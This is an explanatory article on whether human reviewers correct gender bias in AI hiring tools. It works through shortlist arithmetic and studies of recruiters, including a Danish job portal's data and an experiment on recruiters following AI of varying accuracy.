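### What a reviewer can do with a skewed shortlist

Suppose 500 men and 500 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job. A biased tool passes 70 men and 30 women to a reviewer, who has no preference for either sex and picks 20 people to interview. The reviewer picks about 14 men and 6 women. The impact ratio is 1.0 for the reviewer's step but still 0.43 for the whole process.

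To interview ten women and ten men, the reviewer would have to pick a third of the women the tool passed and a seventh of the men, which means picking women at about 2.3 times the men's rate. An unbiased reviewer has no reason to do that, and it wouldn't help the 470 women the tool rejected, because the reviewer never sees their applications.

Review can work better if the applicants differ in quality and the tool has deducted points from every woman. The 30 women on the shortlist then had to meet a higher standard than the 70 men. If quality follows the same bell curve for both sexes, the best 20 of the 1,000 applicants are about ten men and ten women, all of whom are on the shortlist. A reviewer who judged quality perfectly would pick those 20 and undo the bias. A reviewer whose judgments had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality would pick about 13 men and 7 women. If the shortlist had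 only 14 men and 6 women, even a perfect reviewer couldn't undo the bias, because there would be nobody else to choose.

The reviewer is also unlikely to notice the bias from a single list. A fair process that picks five people from equal numbers of men and women will pick four or more men 19% of the time. A tool whose picks are 70% men will do so 53% of the time, so one such list is weak evidence of bias. Over 20 lists, or 100 picks, a fair process would pick 70 or more men less than once in 10,000 attempts. An employer can therefore detect a pattern by adding up its lists, even if no individual recruiter would see it.

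### Why a balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that requiring equal numbers of men and women on every shortlist may change little, even when the hiring manager is unbiased.

Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, with the same range of ability, and a rule makes the tool shortlist the best 50 of each. That is the top 17% of women but only the top 7% of men. The manager then hires ten people from the shortlist. If the manager ranks everyone exactly as the tool does, the best ten are about seven men and three women, the same as without the rule. If the manager's judgment is unrelated to the tool's, everyone on the shortlist has an equal chance, and the manager hires about five of each. Most managers fall between these two cases, and the more they agree with the tool, the less the rule increases the number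 of women hired.

Selecting seven men and three women from this pool would still give equal selection rates. The rule aims to raise women's share of hires above their share of applicants, which differs from treating equal applicants equally.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis ran simulations using nearly 800,000 applications for more than 3,600 jobs at technology firms. Gender-balanced shortlists didn't consistently increase the share of women hired, and in some cases had almost no effect. The results varied by type of job, mainly because the tool's criteria matched the manager's more closely in some jobs than in others. They propose a tool that selects candidates the manager would probably overlook but would still consider competitive. In the simulations, this raised women's share of hires more than the usual fairness rules did, with little loss of quality. No manager chose from these shortlists,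 though, and real managers might react differently to unfamiliar candidates.

### The Jobindex study

The strongest evidence that review helps comes from the Danish job portal Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers analyzed its records for 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the AI recommended 100 people from the CV database. Recruiters checked these recommendations for 37,070 jobs but not for the other 21,695.

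Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. To see what the AI would have done alone, they assumed that for each job it would contact as many candidates as the recruiters had, starting from the top of its ranking. They also calculated the ratio for the CVs that recruiters viewed in the search results and for those they opened.

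| Who chose | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Their choices from the AI's list | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Their choices from later searches | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

If the database held equal numbers of men and women, 100 contacts would include about 41 women if the AI chose alone, 45 if recruiters worked without it and 46 if they consulted it. Most of the improvement over the AI alone therefore comes from having a recruiter choose. It is uncertain whether the difference of about one woman between recruiters with and without the AI is statistically significant, because Kaya and Bogers report a significant gap of 0.063 between the two ratios, but the ratios in their table differ by only 0.041.

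Recruiters partly corrected the skew in the AI's list when they chose whom to contact. For these jobs, the ratio was 0.66 for the full list of 100 and 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from it. Recruiters picked women from the list at about 1.2 times the men's rate, but equal contact rates would have required about 1.5 times. By contrast, participants in Wilson and colleagues' laboratory study largely copied the bias in the AI recommendations they were shown.

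Kaya and Bogers credit recruiters' closer attention to the people they contacted, and suggest that recruiters may have been seeking diversity, perhaps without realizing it. Jobindex masks gender, but recruiters could still have noticed proxies for it. Alternatively, the women on the list may have been stronger on average because they had to meet a higher standard to get on it, as in the example with the point deduction. The records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

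Later searches raised the overall ratio for the recruiters who consulted the AI. Judging from the ratios, only about a quarter of their contacts came from the AI's list. They could search the whole database for people the AI had missed, which a reviewer with only a shortlist can't do. For that reviewer, 0.79 is a better guide than 0.85, but it may still be too optimistic, because the Jobindex recruiters had 100 recommendations to choose from and didn't have to contact any of them.

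### Whether consulting the AI made later searches fairer

Kaya and Bogers call the combination "more than the sum of its parts" because recruiters searched more evenly after looking at the AI's list than when they skipped it. But recruiters decided for each job whether to check the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start.

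The AI's recommendations offer a check on this because it produced a list for every job, whether or not the recruiter used it. The full list had a ratio of 0.66 for jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.64 for all jobs, which implies about 0.61 for jobs where they didn't. Recruiters had no influence on the lists, so the difference of about 0.05 must come from the jobs or the available candidates. That is slightly more than the 0.04 difference in whom recruiters finally contacted, so differences between the jobs could explain the entire advantage of recruiters who consulted the AI.

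The results at each stage of the search are consistent with this. Among recruiters who saw the recommendations, the CVs viewed in later searches already had a ratio of 0.75, compared with 0.69 among those who skipped the list. Both groups then contacted women at roughly 1.2 times the rate at which they contacted men. Seeing the recommendations may have changed what recruiters searched for, but it didn't noticeably change how they chose among the CVs they found.

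The comparison between recruiters and the AI is more reliable because it uses the same jobs for both. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top picks and 0.85 for the candidates recruiters contacted. Where they skipped it, the ratios were about 0.68 and 0.81.

These ratios don't measure how much discrimination occurred, because the main comparison covers all available CVs, not just those of equally qualified people. If Jobindex fills more jobs for electricians than for nurses, a fair recruiter will contact more men. Kaya and Bogers also compared men and women within 87 job categories, and recruiters were more likely to contact women in only 13 of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, and 1.39 for executive management. In childcare it was 0.73, even though women had 64% of the CVs. The mix of jobs therefore probably doesn't fully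 explain why recruiters were less likely to contact women, but people in the same category can still differ in experience or in the work they want.

Errors in identifying gender are a smaller concern. Jobindex stopped asking candidates for their gender in September 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names when candidates hadn't stated it. In tests, the method was almost always right when it gave an answer, and the trends were the same among candidates who had stated their gender.

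Contacting women and men more evenly didn't seem to reduce candidates' interest. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies (a correlation of 0.07). Kaya, who works for the company, was the only one of the two researchers with access to the data.

### Recruiters who overrule an accurate tool

Recruiters can also make a tool's results worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to use mathematical ability alone to decide whom to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each decision had a right answer.

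Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI, with a perfect AI, or with one that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows estimates for the other 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
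|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because recruiters stop paying attention. The evidence for reduced attention is fairly good, since recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one. The evidence for worse decisions is weak, since the one-point difference in recruiters' accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the less accurate AI scored 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference.

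Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions also praised the better AI more warmly, so recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the accuracy figure. Collins considers it more important that recruiters lowered accuracy by overruling the better AI. Automatically following it would have made 85% of the employer's decisions correct, but the recruiters got 74% right.

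That is a strong argument for leaving recruiters out of a narrow prediction with a known answer. It doesn't settle whether they should review a tool that might be biased, because the experiment didn't compare groups. If a tool misjudged 110 of 900 men and 40 of 100 women, its overall accuracy would be 85%, but its error rate would be 12% for men and 40% for women. Reviewers would help if they corrected mainly the errors about women, but overruling the tool at random would make decisions less accurate for both sexes.

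### What recruiters leave unchecked

Recruiters may believe they are reviewing a tool's work when they aren't. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt they controlled hiring decisions, but many described relying on output they rarely checked.

One recruiter used an AI filter for initial screening and saw no need to double-check the candidates it removed. Another had an AI agent screen resumes and advanced the 15% it approved to interviews "almost blindly". This recruiter still felt in control because the agent followed instructions and the recruiter remained responsible for the result. But someone who accepts every approval and never looks at the other 85% exercises no judgment about who gets an interview, even though they are responsible for the result.

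AI also influenced decisions before anyone compared candidates. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarize interviews. One recruiter sent AI summaries to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A recruiting director described a team that used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong, which led to inappropriate rankings.

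An irrelevant item in a rubric could disadvantage one group even if a person does all the scoring. A name-swap experiment might not reveal this, because the same rubric would apply to both versions of a resume. New York's audit law probably wouldn't cover an AI that only writes the rubric, since it doesn't score or recommend anyone. Surati and colleagues make a similar point about European law, which focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing and may not cover AI's influence on decisions that people formally make.

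Some recruiters had also become suspicious of polished resumes because applicants use AI to tailor them to job descriptions. They reported relying instead on gut instinct and a sense of who would fit the company's culture. This reduces their dependence on AI but gives their own biases more influence, as one of them acknowledged. Another recruiter, by contrast, had been reluctant to consider an applicant whom a colleague already knew, but hired the person after ChatGPT shortlisted them and they did well on a test.

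These interviews show how unchecked steps arise, but not how common they are or whether they lead to discrimination. Surati and colleagues looked for recruiters who used generative AI and contacted 560 people to find most of the 22 they interviewed. The recruiters described their work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy.

Recruiters may also review the wrong information. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Cruz on using AI and social media to collect information unrelated to skills, such as political leanings and willingness to relocate. A recruiter who reads such a profile carefully may give that information more weight.

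### Effects on interviews and hires

Kaya and Bogers say that few real-world studies compare hiring by people, by AI and by both together. Their study stops when recruiters contact candidates, and LinkedIn's test of its reordered lists didn't track hires either. Simulations by Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest that a more balanced list is a poor substitute for data on hires.

Axios' *When robots are recruiters* (2020) reports that MIT professor Danielle Li and colleagues used a Fortune 500 company's data to test algorithms that chose applicants for first-round interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One was a conventional model that made predictions from past data. HR Dive's *MIT* (2020) reports that algorithms that give weight to exploration may improve both the diversity and the quality of candidates.

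An algorithm that explores gives some credit to applicants about whom it is uncertain. One standard method adds a bonus to each applicant's estimated chance of success:

score = estimated chance + 2 × standard error of the estimate

Suppose 80 of 400 past interviewees with a common background succeeded (20%), and 1 of 10 with an unusual background did (10%). A conventional model would rank the common background higher. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus of two standard errors to each group's success rate. The standard errors are 2 points for the first group and about 9.5 for the second, so the groups score 24% and 29%, and the algorithm selects someone from the second group for an interview. If more people from that group fail, the bonus shrinks and the algorithm stops ranking them higher. If they succeed, the employer learns that it was wrong to overlook the group.

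A conventional model may never reveal this, because it learns from people who got interviews. If it rejects everyone with the unusual background, its estimate stays at 1 in 10. The method can increase diversity without using race or sex if applicants from underrepresented groups also tend to have backgrounds the employer has rarely tried. The drawback is that some of the extra interviews will go to people who turn out to be unsuitable.

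A test on a company's past data also can't fully show what would happen in practice. The company knows how its interviewees performed, but researchers have to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed. A live experiment could randomly assign job openings to an exploring algorithm, a conventional one or recruiters working alone, then compare interviews, offers and later job performance by group.
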